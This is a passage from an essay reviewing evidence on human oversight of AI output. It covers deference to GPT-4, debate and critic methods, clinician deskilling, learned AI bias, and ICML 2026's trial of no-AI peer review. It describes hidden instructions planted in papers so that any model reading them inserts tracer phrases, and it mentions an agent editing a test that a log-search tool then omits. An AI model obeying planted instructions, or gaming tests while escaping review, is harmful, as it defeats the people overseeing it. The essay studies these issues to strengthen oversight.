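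About half the participants also received six research questions for each case, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The questions did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. For the cases that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its questions would have led a non-expert towards the right answer. The experts approved of only 55% of the questions that GPT-4 had labelled high priority.

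Searching the web made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." The same happened among the later participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

Good research turns up objections more often when an answer is wrong, so on average it should lower people's confidence in wrong answers, even though they can reasonably trust an answer somewhat more when they find no objection. Recchia and colleagues attribute the opposite result to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. People may have counted every claim they could confirm as support for GPT-4's conclusion, even if the mistake lay elsewhere.

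The experiment cannot fully establish this explanation, because both main groups saw GPT-4's answer before they searched. The web pages on those 12 questions might have misled even people who had not seen that answer. The questions were also difficult for people without training in the subject, and the researchers say the bias might be weaker among experts.

Another ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Their standard deviation was 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who had seen GPT-4's answers without its research questions. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and another two scored lower than nearly all of them.

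The small spread in scores among people who saw GPT-4's answers suggests that they tended to get the same questions right and wrong. If each person had an independent 74% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 6 points. Someone who always copied GPT-4 would have scored exactly 75%. Some questions were probably hard for everyone, which would also lead to shared mistakes, and ten people who weren't randomly assigned are a weak comparison. Still, two groups can have the same average accuracy but differ greatly in how often their members make the same mistakes.

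In this experiment, GPT-4's answer was also what the reviewers were judging. A developer can hide a second model's comments, but reviewers still have to read the answer itself, so even human-only review exposes them to any persuasive argument that comes with it. Recchia and colleagues add that people who expect a capable model to be right may already lean towards the answer they think it would give. Someone checking whether a model is honest may start with a similar assumption.

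### Knowing the answer or deferring

Earlier research was more encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than people or the model did alone. The researchers suggested that people benefited from cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts.

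Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and suggest that people used a simpler strategy, answering the questions they already knew and otherwise deferring to the model. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. People did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

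For example, suppose a model is right on 60% of questions and a person knows the answers to 30%, and the model is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. If the person answers the 30 in every 100 that they know and copies the model on the other 70, they will get 72 right. That is 12 points better than the model alone and far better than the person alone, even though the person never found a flaw in the model's reasoning.

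If the model is right 95% of the time, the same person raises accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. They still correct 30% of its errors, because the example assumes their knowledge is independent of the model's. In practice, a person can independently check only what they know about, and a better model will probably know much of that already, so the person will be unable to correct a growing share of the remaining errors.

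This explanation is plausible but not proven. Hard questions may lead to both longer conversations and more errors, even if nobody uses the strategy. The explanation also doesn't account for everything Bowman and colleagues found. They also asked people about stories that nobody could have known beforehand and that were too long to read in the time allowed. People working with the model did better than the model alone on that task too, and their accuracy was not clearly related to the length of the conversation.

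### AI critics and debates

An AI critic points out possible faults and leaves the person to decide whether they are real. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of AI-generated code. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

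In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The method relies on true claims being easier to defend than false ones. In early tests in 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that neither one nor two rounds of argument helped people answer hard questions about a text.

Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. But the adviser in those comparisons argued for the wrong answer half the time, so anyone who trusted it would do badly. In ordinary use, a model argues for its own answer and is usually right more than half the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with debate, or any similar method, than with a leading model that simply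 explained its own answer.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028). The researchers measured what judges believed beforehand, so the gain can't be explained by judges already knowing the answers. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, but accuracy there rose only from 50.6% to 58.4%, which is no evidence of a real effect (p = 1.0). A before-and-after gain also can't show that debate is better than a single explanation. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses debate mainly to produce training signals, not to help people judge.

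A debate makes simple deference harder because the judge can't agree with both sides, but it can still leave out relevant facts. If the same model generates both arguments and has no information about a drug's withdrawal, neither argument will include it. A judge who relies on the debate won't learn of the withdrawal, even if they weigh the arguments perfectly.

### Evidence that the AI selected

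People who see only quotations must still judge for themselves whether the quotations support a sentence. A verdict lets them skip that step, and DeepMind's results suggest that people often skipped it.

Legal reviewers also seem to benefit from help with sources. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) covers cases in which a court may rule against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Across 204 paired comparisons, reviewers whose AI assistant supplied citations were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate than unassisted reviewers. They were better at both rejecting faulty requests and accepting sound ones. However, they were reviewing legal filings, not AI output, so the result doesn't show whether reviewers with such help stay independent of the model that produced the work.

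Evidence that an AI system selects is still a shared input. In DeepMind's experiment, software confirmed that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results. But the researchers took the quotations from a run that had reached the AI's majority verdict, and the AI had to cite each one in its reasoning. Raters who saw only the quotations were therefore reading the evidence the AI had used to justify a verdict they couldn't see.

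This selection did no measurable harm, perhaps because the AI had sometimes found the right passage and misread it. Raters could also search the web themselves if the quotations seemed insufficient. Both safeguards may be missing elsewhere. For example, a reviewer might see only the log passages that an AI search tool returned, and the tool might have left out the line in which the agent edited a test.

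Giving five reviewers the same passages adds a further risk, because all five would miss that line for the same reason. DeepMind's majority votes are a limited test of how much shared evidence makes people err together. On the 280 sentences, raters who saw quotations were right 75.1% of the time individually and 84.5% by majority vote. Voting helped, so the raters can't all have made the same mistakes. But five fully independent raters of that accuracy would be right about 90% of the time by majority vote. Hard sentences could explain the whole gap, so it doesn't prove that the shared quotations caused any of it.

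Human reviewers and AI systems can also be corrected against the same standard. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes an operation in which human reviewers and an AI judge were both scored against auditors' labels, and both came closer to those labels over time. The researchers caution that some of the evidence comes from fixing problems as they arose rather than from controlled comparisons. They also found that people did better on some aspects and the AI judge on others, and they recommend keeping both. But if the auditors misunderstand what counts as a fault, their feedback can teach the same mistake to the people and the model, and both will still score well.

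## Does regular use of AI change how people judge without it?

DeepMind's practised raters did better without help than beginners had, and some of them may have learned how to check a claim by watching the AI assistant. Regular use of AI can therefore improve how reviewers judge without it. It can also make their judgement worse, because people may lose skills they no longer practise, or learn to judge as the AI does and repeat its mistakes when they work without it.

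Lost skill and learned error affect a second check differently. In the earlier invented example, the AI misses 100 of 1,000 faults and the unassisted person misses 200, including 20 of the AI's 100. Suppose this person uses the AI for a year and then goes back to reviewing alone.

| Reviewer working without AI | Misses out of 1,000 faults | Misses out of the 100 faults the AI missed | Faults that pass both checks |
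|---|---|---|---|
| Before using AI | 200 | 20 | 2% |
| After losing skill | 300 | 30 | 3% |
| After learning the AI's errors | 200 | 60 | 6% |

The reviewer who learns the AI's errors is no less accurate overall than before, but now finds more of the faults that the AI also finds and fewer of the ones it misses. As a result, three times as many faults get past both the reviewer and the AI. A test of the reviewer's accuracy without the AI would detect a loss of skill, but it would miss this change.

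Losing skill does less damage if reviewers lose it only at tasks the AI does well. If all 100 extra misses were faults that the AI catches, only 2% of faults would still pass both checks, as long as the developer kept the AI check running.

### Colonoscopies on days without AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen during the procedure. Each centre used the system on some days and not on others. The researchers left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the AI arrived, then compared unassisted procedures from about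 three months before its arrival with those from about three months after.

Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unassisted colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 unassisted colonoscopies (22.4%), a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. Their situation resembled that of a reviewer who uses AI on most cases and then has to judge one alone.

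However, the centres' workload and patients also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if no new tool had been introduced. The later patients were also slightly younger and more often male. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall in detection, but the researchers did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so other differences may remain.

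The results with AI don't show why detection without it fell. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of AI-assisted procedures. This is also below the 28.4% they found without AI a few months earlier, although that difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload or healthier patients would lower detection in both kinds of procedure, with AI making up part of the shortfall, but so would doctors becoming less attentive. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed a group of doctors who worked during the same months and never had the AI.

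The fall was also uneven. The detection rate for the five women among the 19 doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, so five people account for about two thirds of the overall change. Sex may have nothing to do with it, because the centres with the highest detection rates at the start fell furthest, and unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per procedure did not change.

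### Skill or habit?

Osmani also doubts that a doctor with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months and suggests that doctors may only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated and focused when they worked without the AI. The cause matters for review because a reviewer who has only stopped trying can start again without having to relearn the skill.

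Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favourable reading in a letter with the same title as the study. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. A doctor with AI might spend less effort watching for growths and more on exposing hidden stretches of the bowel. That would match the harmless version of the invented example, in which the person gets worse only at what the AI does well.

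Another letter to the same journal, from Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, takes the opposite view. They fear that doctors start looking for the AI's marks instead of growths, and miss the flat, hard-to-see ones that AI also tends to overlook. Nobody knows which reading is right, because Budzyń and colleagues did not record whether the AI would have caught the adenomas that doctors missed on days without it. In their reply to the letters, they describe their study as a way of generating hypotheses. *Augmentation or erosion?* similarly calls the result a signal from a single study that may be confounded.

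### Later studies found no loss

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

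| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. When they later worked without it, their overall detection rate was still higher than at the start. That gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each procedure, because the doctors with the lowest rates did few of the later procedures. Neither group showed a clear loss or lasting benefit.

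This is weaker evidence against skill loss than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error still allows a fall of about five percentage points, close to the six-point fall in Poland. The AI had made no visible difference to these doctors while they used it, perhaps because they tended to ignore it, which would also make them unlikely to become dependent on it. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase. That phase came on average two years after their first procedure in the study, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. The study also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would have missed any decline in spotting them, which is where the Polish decline may have been.

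Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the loss may fade after people stop using the tool, but that would do little to help a developer whose reviewers use AI every day.

A Japanese study doesn't fit that explanation easily. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a hospital that installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over three years. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of procedures before the AI was installed improved even when working without it, and the others stayed about the same. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53, many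 more than in either European study.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on this study, goes too far in calling it the first robust evidence that long use of such AI does not deskill doctors. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, people may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who worked without AI during those years. The editorial also notes that the study covered one centre and that developers of the AI system took part in the research.

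A developer can't tell from these three studies whether experienced reviewers will lose much skill within months. Colonoscopy also differs from transcript review because it is a live visual search, in which a few seconds of inattention can mean missing a growth for good. A transcript reviewer can go back to an earlier line, so a small loss of vigilance may matter less, but losing the ability to interpret what the agent did would matter just as much.

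### People who never acquire the skill

People who use AI from the start of their careers may never acquire the skill that a doctor with 27 years of experience can fall back on. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and the researchers also prompted half to use an AI assistant. In a quiz on what they had learned, the group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was especially wide on questions about finding errors in code.

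Reviewers look for errors, so this result bears more directly on AI development than the colonoscopy studies do. But the engineers took the quiz soon after a single task, and it measured how much they had learned about something new rather than any loss of earlier knowledge. An AI company might see the effect a few years later, when engineers who learned its systems through an assistant start reviewing changes to them.

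Experiments with students show a similar pattern. According to The Independent Singapore's *The AI shortcut*, the economist Alp Sungu and his colleagues found that high-school students solved maths problems better with tools such as ChatGPT but, once the tools were taken away, did worse than students who had never used them. These students, too, were still learning.

Lenharo cites a study of skill loss after long use of automation, which Tapani Rinta-Kahila published in 2018. The accountants in the study had relied on an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Evidently, even experienced people can lose skills if they go long enough without practice. But people who review AI-assisted work every day get more practice than the accountants did, because they still read logs and reach verdicts.

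### Repeating the AI's errors after it has gone

The evidence on learned error comes mostly from one line of experiments. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, invented a disease and asked people to diagnose it from images of dark and light cells. In one version of the task, a sample was positive if dark cells outnumbered light ones. Some participants also saw a label they believed came from an AI system. The label was right for 50 of 60 samples. It was wrong for all ten samples with 40% dark cells, which were labeled positive.

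In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who had the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten samples, compared with 0.69 for those without it. In a second experiment, 199 people did the same task, and then everyone classified 25 more samples without the AI. Those who had worked with the AI kept making its errors.

They did so even though the rule was simple and they could check every sample against it by eye. A reviewer deciding whether an agent meant to deceive has no such rule, and so has less to help them notice errors they learned from the AI. The experiments may therefore understate the risk. But they may also overstate it, because the AI always made the same mistake on one recognisable kind of sample, which is easier to learn than a scattered set of errors.

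*Augmentation or erosion?* does not cover these experiments. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) describes a later one, from 2025, in which Vicente and colleagues gave 86 medical students a similar task. The AI was accurate on most cases but consistently wrong on one difficult kind. After it was removed, the students who had used it were more accurate on the kinds of case it had judged correctly, but they also reproduced its error and extended it to further cases.

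Learning a lower threshold from the AI could produce both effects. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* points out that the AI's error is equivalent to using a lower threshold. The AI calls a sample positive when 40% of its cells are dark, although the rule requires more than half. A student who picks up this threshold will misjudge those samples, but will also be less likely to miss a true positive with 60% dark cells.

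Reviewers could learn a shifted threshold in the same way. Suppose a monitoring model labels a transcript deceptive only if the agent states its intention outright. A reviewer who adopts that standard will wrongly accuse fewer honest agents but miss more dishonest ones. On a test set of mostly honest transcripts, this reviewer might even seem to have improved.

### Can a warning prevent it?

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tried to reduce the errors people learn from AI by telling them about its mistakes beforehand. In one experiment with 175 students, some read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some read that it was right 80% of the time, and the rest got no information. Emphasising the errors made students less likely to follow bad suggestions and less likely to take on the AI's bias. In a second experiment, a general warning that AI can be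 mistaken or biased also helped.

A third experiment added people who read the warning but never saw the AI's suggestions. They made fewer errors than people who read the warning and then used the AI, so the warning had reduced the harm but not eliminated it. Whether the AI's errors were false alarms or false reassurances made no significant difference.

In all these experiments, participants judged about 25 samples without the AI, shortly after working with it. The results show that people can keep making an AI system's errors after they stop using it, but not whether they would still make them a month later. Reviewers at an AI company see far more cases than the participants did, which gives them longer to absorb the AI's standards, and they often return to the AI within hours, so the effect has little time to fade. But colleagues or users may also tell them when they get something wrong,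 which could correct these errors.

Some evidence comes from experts at work. Vicente and Matute cite a case study in which Kwong and colleagues observed that a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively guessed the model's criteria and unintentionally adopted them. This is closer to an experienced reviewer's situation than any experiment with invented tissue samples, but it is a single case, and the explanation is the researchers' interpretation.

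Forecasting may be a counterexample. Spiro found that human forecasters' errors resembled those of AI models less after ChatGPT's release, with the correlation across subject areas falling from 0.87 to −0.28. If people had been absorbing AI errors on a large scale, the correlation should have risen. This is weak evidence that people resist such influence, since the comparison uses only five subject areas and the later questions may have differed. Spiro also worries that a model that has learned a common human bias may confirm it to the next person who asks, giving that person less reason to reconsider.

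### Opinions

Some checkpoints have no right answer. A rater who picks the better of two replies is partly giving an opinion, and AI can change opinions too. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people online to write a post on whether social media is good for society, in a study titled *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. Some of them had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant influenced both what these people wrote and the views they gave in a survey afterwards.

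The survey came right after the writing, and the topic required no expertise, so the experiment can't show that a specialist's considered view would shift or that the shift would last. But it suggests that an assistant could affect people's later judgments made without it, even if it never gave them a verdict. For example, an investigator might write up dozens of incidents with an assistant that habitually describes misconduct as an honest mistake. Even without asking it what to conclude, the investigator could come to see the next incident that way. This example is speculative, but it follows the same pattern as the experiment.

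Regular AI use probably poses a greater risk to raters' judgment than to investigators'. An investigator can check an opinion against the log, but a rater choosing between two acceptable answers often has nothing to check it against. If many raters draft their everyday messages with the same assistant, their preferences could shift in the same direction, and a developer would see only higher agreement among them.

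### Effort and standards of evidence

Some people who lose access to AI seem to give up sooner. The Independent Singapore reports on an April 2026 preprint by Grace Liu of Carnegie Mellon University and her colleagues, in which people practised questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. After the researchers removed the AI assistant, people who had used it had more trouble answering correctly than people who had never had it, and skipped more questions. Skipping a question may show a lack of persistence as much as a lack of ability. The effect appeared soon after the AI was removed, and participants had no professional reason to take the questions seriously.

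A reviewer who puts in less effort may stop looking once the evidence seems good enough. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) compared AI that recommends an answer with AI built around hypotheses for the person to weigh. They used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to distinguish two kinds of case from the amount of evidence the person wants before deciding. The 290 participants performed equally well with either AI, but those who got recommendations settled for less evidence and so made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible as novices.

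Benk and Miller compared two ways of presenting AI help, so their result is only indirect evidence about judgement without AI. But it shows why a developer might overlook such a change. If reviewers kept the lower standard when working alone, their overall accuracy could stay the same while they cleared more of the faulty cases.

Reviewers may also relax because they expect AI to back them up, even if they never see its output. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment with mammograms in which readers' ability to detect cancer fell significantly when they expected AI support. A human-only reviewer at an AI company usually knows that a monitoring model is checking the same transcripts. Hiding the model's verdict prevents the reviewer from copying it, but they may still search less thoroughly because they assume the model will catch what they miss.

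## Do reviewers told to work without AI comply, and do their verdicts differ?

Researchers can take AI away from the people they study, but an organisation that wants human-only review usually has to rely on an instruction, which its reviewers may ignore. The best evidence on whether reviewers comply, and whether the instruction changes their verdicts, comes from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where 17,886 reviewers handled 24,661 papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run with the organisers and an anonymous survey afterwards.

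Unlike staff at a checkpoint, most conference reviewers are unpaid, and they work on their own computers, where nobody can see what else is open. But they judge technical work in AI developers' own field, and many use AI when the rules allow it.

### Two policies and two random draws

ICML's conservative policy required human-only review, banning language models at every stage except for accidental use through tools such as web search and grammar checkers. The permissive policy allowed AI assistance but left judging the paper to the reviewer. Reviewers could ask a model to explain parts of the paper, find related work and polish the finished review. They could not ask it to summarize the paper, identify its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors or draft the review.

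Authors could insist on the no-AI policy, and did so for 29% of papers in the main track. Among reviewers, 16% wanted the no-AI policy, 34% wanted the permissive one and 50% would accept either. Reviewers who broke the no-AI policy had agreed to it. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the organisers' account of enforcement, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) stress that nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy was assigned to the no-AI one.

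In the first random draw, the organisers took the 16,877 papers whose authors had allowed the permissive policy and switched 1,686 of them to no-AI review. The other 15,191 could still have both reviewers who were allowed to use AI and reviewers who were not. Judging from the total number of reviews, only about 60% of the reviews on those papers came from reviewers allowed to use AI, so the contrast between the two sets of papers was weaker than the labels suggest.

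The second draw was among reviewers who would accept either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed AI. The organisers put 1,008 of them under the no-AI policy and 912 under the permissive one. Kim and colleagues then compared the two groups' reviews of the same paper, using the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group.

| Outcome | Papers switched to no-AI | Papers left under the permissive policy | Difference between reviewers of the same paper (permissive minus no-AI) |
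|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | not compared |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 |
| Reviewers' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 |
| Length of review (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 |
| Quality rating, on a standardised scale | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 |

The verdicts barely differed between the policies. In the comparison of papers, the true difference in mean score is unlikely to exceed about 0.05 on the six-point scale. Acceptance rates are less informative than scores, because the difference in acceptance rates has a margin of error of about two percentage points and because ICML had announced that it would compensate for any systematic gap in scoring between the policies.

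Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy in the comparison of papers, and slightly longer in the comparison of reviewers. Area chairs, the senior researchers who supervise reviewers, rated the quality of reviews a little higher under the permissive policy in the first comparison but not in the second. When Kim and colleagues adjusted for length, about half of that gain disappeared. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information.

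Reviewers who had used AI thought it helped much more than this. In the survey, 76% of them said it had improved their reviews, and 57% said it had made them more confident in their evaluations. The trial can't prove them wrong, because it compared policies rather than comparing AI users with non-users. But a developer who asks reviewers whether the AI is helping should expect a flattering answer.

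### Three counts of rule-breaking

Estimates of how many people broke the no-AI rule vary enormously with the method.

| Method | What it can detect | Under the no-AI policy | Under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in the paper | A model read the file and its wording reached the submitted review | about 1.5% of reviews | about 2.9% of reviews |
| Anonymous survey | Any use that the reviewer remembers and admits | 22.5% of reviewers | 91.5% of reviewers (36.5% admitted a forbidden use) |
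| Text classifier, randomised reviewers only | AI-like wording in the submitted review | 51.8% of reviews not rated human-written | 64.6% of reviews not rated human-written |

The hidden text in each PDF was an instruction to include two particular phrases in any review of the paper. A language model would read the instruction, but a person would not normally see it. The organisers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, searched the reviews for them, and had a person check every match. Rao, Kumar and colleagues had developed the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025). With strict controls, it flagged none of the older conference reviews they tested, in which no phrases had been planted.

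Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of even one false match among all the no-AI reviews at 1 in 10,000. They found 795 matching reviews by 506 people. Each match is very strong evidence that a model helped write the review, but the method detects only one kind of use, which they describe as perhaps the most "egregious and careless". It does not detect reviewers who let a model influence their opinion of the paper and then wrote the review themselves.

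The survey could in principle cover every kind of AI use. Of 732 reviewers who said they had been under the no-AI policy, 165 (22.5%) admitted using a language model. Only about 7% of all reviewers took part, and the organisers had excluded those already caught. Reviewers with the conference's top award were over-represented, but correcting for that raised the rate only to 23.3%. The exclusion and reviewers' reluctance to admit use both suggest that the true rate is higher. Reviewers with strong views on AI may also have been more likely to respond, which would bias the result in an unknown direction.

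Reviewers under the permissive policy also reported using AI in ways that ICML had forbidden: 24% had used it to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16% to draft an outline or parts of the review, and 15% to identify strengths or weaknesses. More of them, 41%, had used it to check the paper's technical correctness. The policy did not explicitly mention this use, although technical correctness is one of the main things a reviewer is supposed to judge.

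People who admitted inappropriate or doubtful use often blamed their workload, a lack of time, or uncertainty about what was allowed. Some of this uncertainty was probably genuine, since about one in ten reviewers could not say which policy had applied to them. One respondent may have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment", which is the kind of use that matters most for independence and that only the survey could reveal.

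For the third count, Kim and colleagues ran 500 reviews from each randomised group through Pangram, a commercial classifier that labels text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. It rated 48.2% of the no-AI reviews as human-written, compared with 35.4% of the permissive ones. Because these reviewers were randomly assigned to a policy, this is the best evidence that the ban reduced AI use, though it also suggests that a lot of AI use continued. The share rated human-written was higher among reviewers who had asked for the no-AI policy than among those who merely accepted it, but it was still only 59%.

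How much this harms a second check depends on what people used the AI for. In the earlier invented example, 2% of faults get past both the AI and an unassisted person. If 22.5% of supposedly human-only reviews simply repeated the AI's verdict, 3.8% of faults would get past both checks. The harm at ICML was probably smaller, because the reviewers who used AI mostly had it polish their text or explain the paper. But a developer who records these reviews as unassisted can't tell which ones repeat the AI's verdict.

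### How far to trust the classifier

Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested Pangram and four other classifiers on reviews of known origin. They took 3,499 conference reviews written between 2013 and 2017, before anyone could have used a modern language model. They had several models write reviews of the same papers, expand a person's main points into a full review, or polish the original text.

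Pangram labelled none of the original reviews as AI-generated or mixed, and recognised 98.3% of the reviews that models had written alone. Polished reviews were much harder to classify. On the more demanding part of the test, which used newer models and more varied prompts, Pangram labelled 74.7% of them human-written, 3.1% AI-generated and the rest mixed. GPTZero, another leading commercial classifier, wrongly labelled a similar share AI-generated, but labelled only 10.5% human-written. The best free classifier missed roughly 30% of the reviews that newer models had written alone.

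For a rule that allows polishing, the 3.1% error rate is the serious problem. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, received more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. If all the reviewers had used a model only for polishing, a 3% error rate would have produced about 2,250 false accusations. Under a complete ban, the problem is missed violations, because Pangram classifies three in four polished reviews as human-written.

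Light polishing is probably not the whole explanation for the result at ICML. If every no-AI reviewer had written a review unaided and then had a model polish it, the rates Saha and colleagues found imply that Pangram would have labelled about 25% of the reviews as AI-generated or mixed, but the actual figure was 52%.

Careless polishing might account for more of it. Saha and colleagues found that models often add content if the reviewer also supplies the paper or doesn't tell them to preserve the meaning, and Pangram is more likely to label such reviews AI-generated. Pangram may also be less accurate on reviews written in 2026, because people who read AI-written prose every day may have begun to write like it. Testing it on reviews from before 2018 can't reveal that problem. Those older reviews were also public, so Pangram's developers may have used some of them in training, though the company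 reports a false-positive rate of only about 1 in 10,000 on human writing.

A more basic limitation is that classifiers examine a review's wording, which doesn't show whether the reviewer's judgement was independent. When a model expanded a person's criticisms, Pangram classified 92.6% of the resulting reviews as AI-generated. It would also classify a review as human-written if the reviewer had put an AI's criticisms into their own words. Saha and colleagues therefore doubt Pangram's widely reported claim that AI wrote 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026. Many of those reviews may have combined a human opinion with AI prose. If so, the claim overstates how often reviewers delegated their judgement.

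### What the near-zero effect can and cannot tell us

The trial compared two rules, and reviewers followed both imperfectly. Kim and colleagues argue that the classifier results differ between the groups, so reviewers ignoring their instructions can't fully explain the lack of an effect. That is right, but the policies only partly changed reviewers' behaviour, which would have diluted any effect of AI use.

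The dilution can be estimated from their figures. Among the sampled reviews, Pangram rated 58.8% as human-written for papers switched to the no-AI policy and 37.0% for papers under the permissive policy, a gap of about 22 percentage points. If AI help raised a reviewer's scores by a quarter of a point on average, the permissive policy would have raised the mean score by only about 0.05, roughly the largest increase that the margin of error allows. So the trial is good evidence against AI making reviewers much more generous or harsher, but it could easily have missed an average shift of a tenth of a point. The calculation assumes that Pangram identifies the reviews in which AI affected the score, which it may not.

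The trial also did not test the kind of assistance that did the most harm in earlier experiments. DeepMind's raters repeated the AI's mistakes mainly when they saw its verdicts, and ICML's permissive policy barred reviewers from asking for verdicts. If everyone had obeyed, the trial would have compared reviewers who had no AI help with reviewers who used AI for explanations and polishing. The result is weak evidence about a developer whose reviewers see "not deceptive" at the top of the screen. The trial would also have missed any carry-over from routine AI use to unaided review, because reviewers in both groups were free to use AI in the rest of their work.

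Reviewers can also lose independence without their average score changing. If two papers each deserve a 3, three reviewers working without AI might give each paper a 2, a 3 and a 4. If they all use an AI that overrates the first paper and underrates the second, they might all give the first a 4 and the second a 2. The six scores average 3 either way, but with the AI the reviewers' errors no longer cancel out within each paper.

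Kim and colleagues do not report how often reviewers of the same paper agreed, but the spread of the papers' mean scores is indirect evidence. If reviewers had begun to share errors as in this example, the mean scores should have spread further apart under the permissive policy. Instead, they were very slightly closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.72 compared with 0.74. This is mildly reassuring but not conclusive, because AI might have drawn reviewers towards the middle of the scale, as ChatGPT's critique may have done with the four people who rated one rejected paper. Reviewers would then have agreed more even as the mean scores moved closer together.

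The trial also didn't measure accuracy, which Kim and colleagues leave for future work. Conferences have no definitive record of which papers are sound. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which researchers inserted a flaw, and only one of 79 human reviews identified it. If unassisted reviewers usually miss such flaws, keeping reviewers from using AI protects very little. But if AI most affects the few reviewers who do find them, the mean score would not show the loss.

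### The dispute over enforcement

ICML found the hidden phrases in reviews by 506 people. Of these, 398 were "reciprocal" reviewers, authors who had to review in return for submitting a paper. The organisers rejected the 497 papers connected with these 398 reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. They also deleted the reviews that contained the phrases, and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews contained them.

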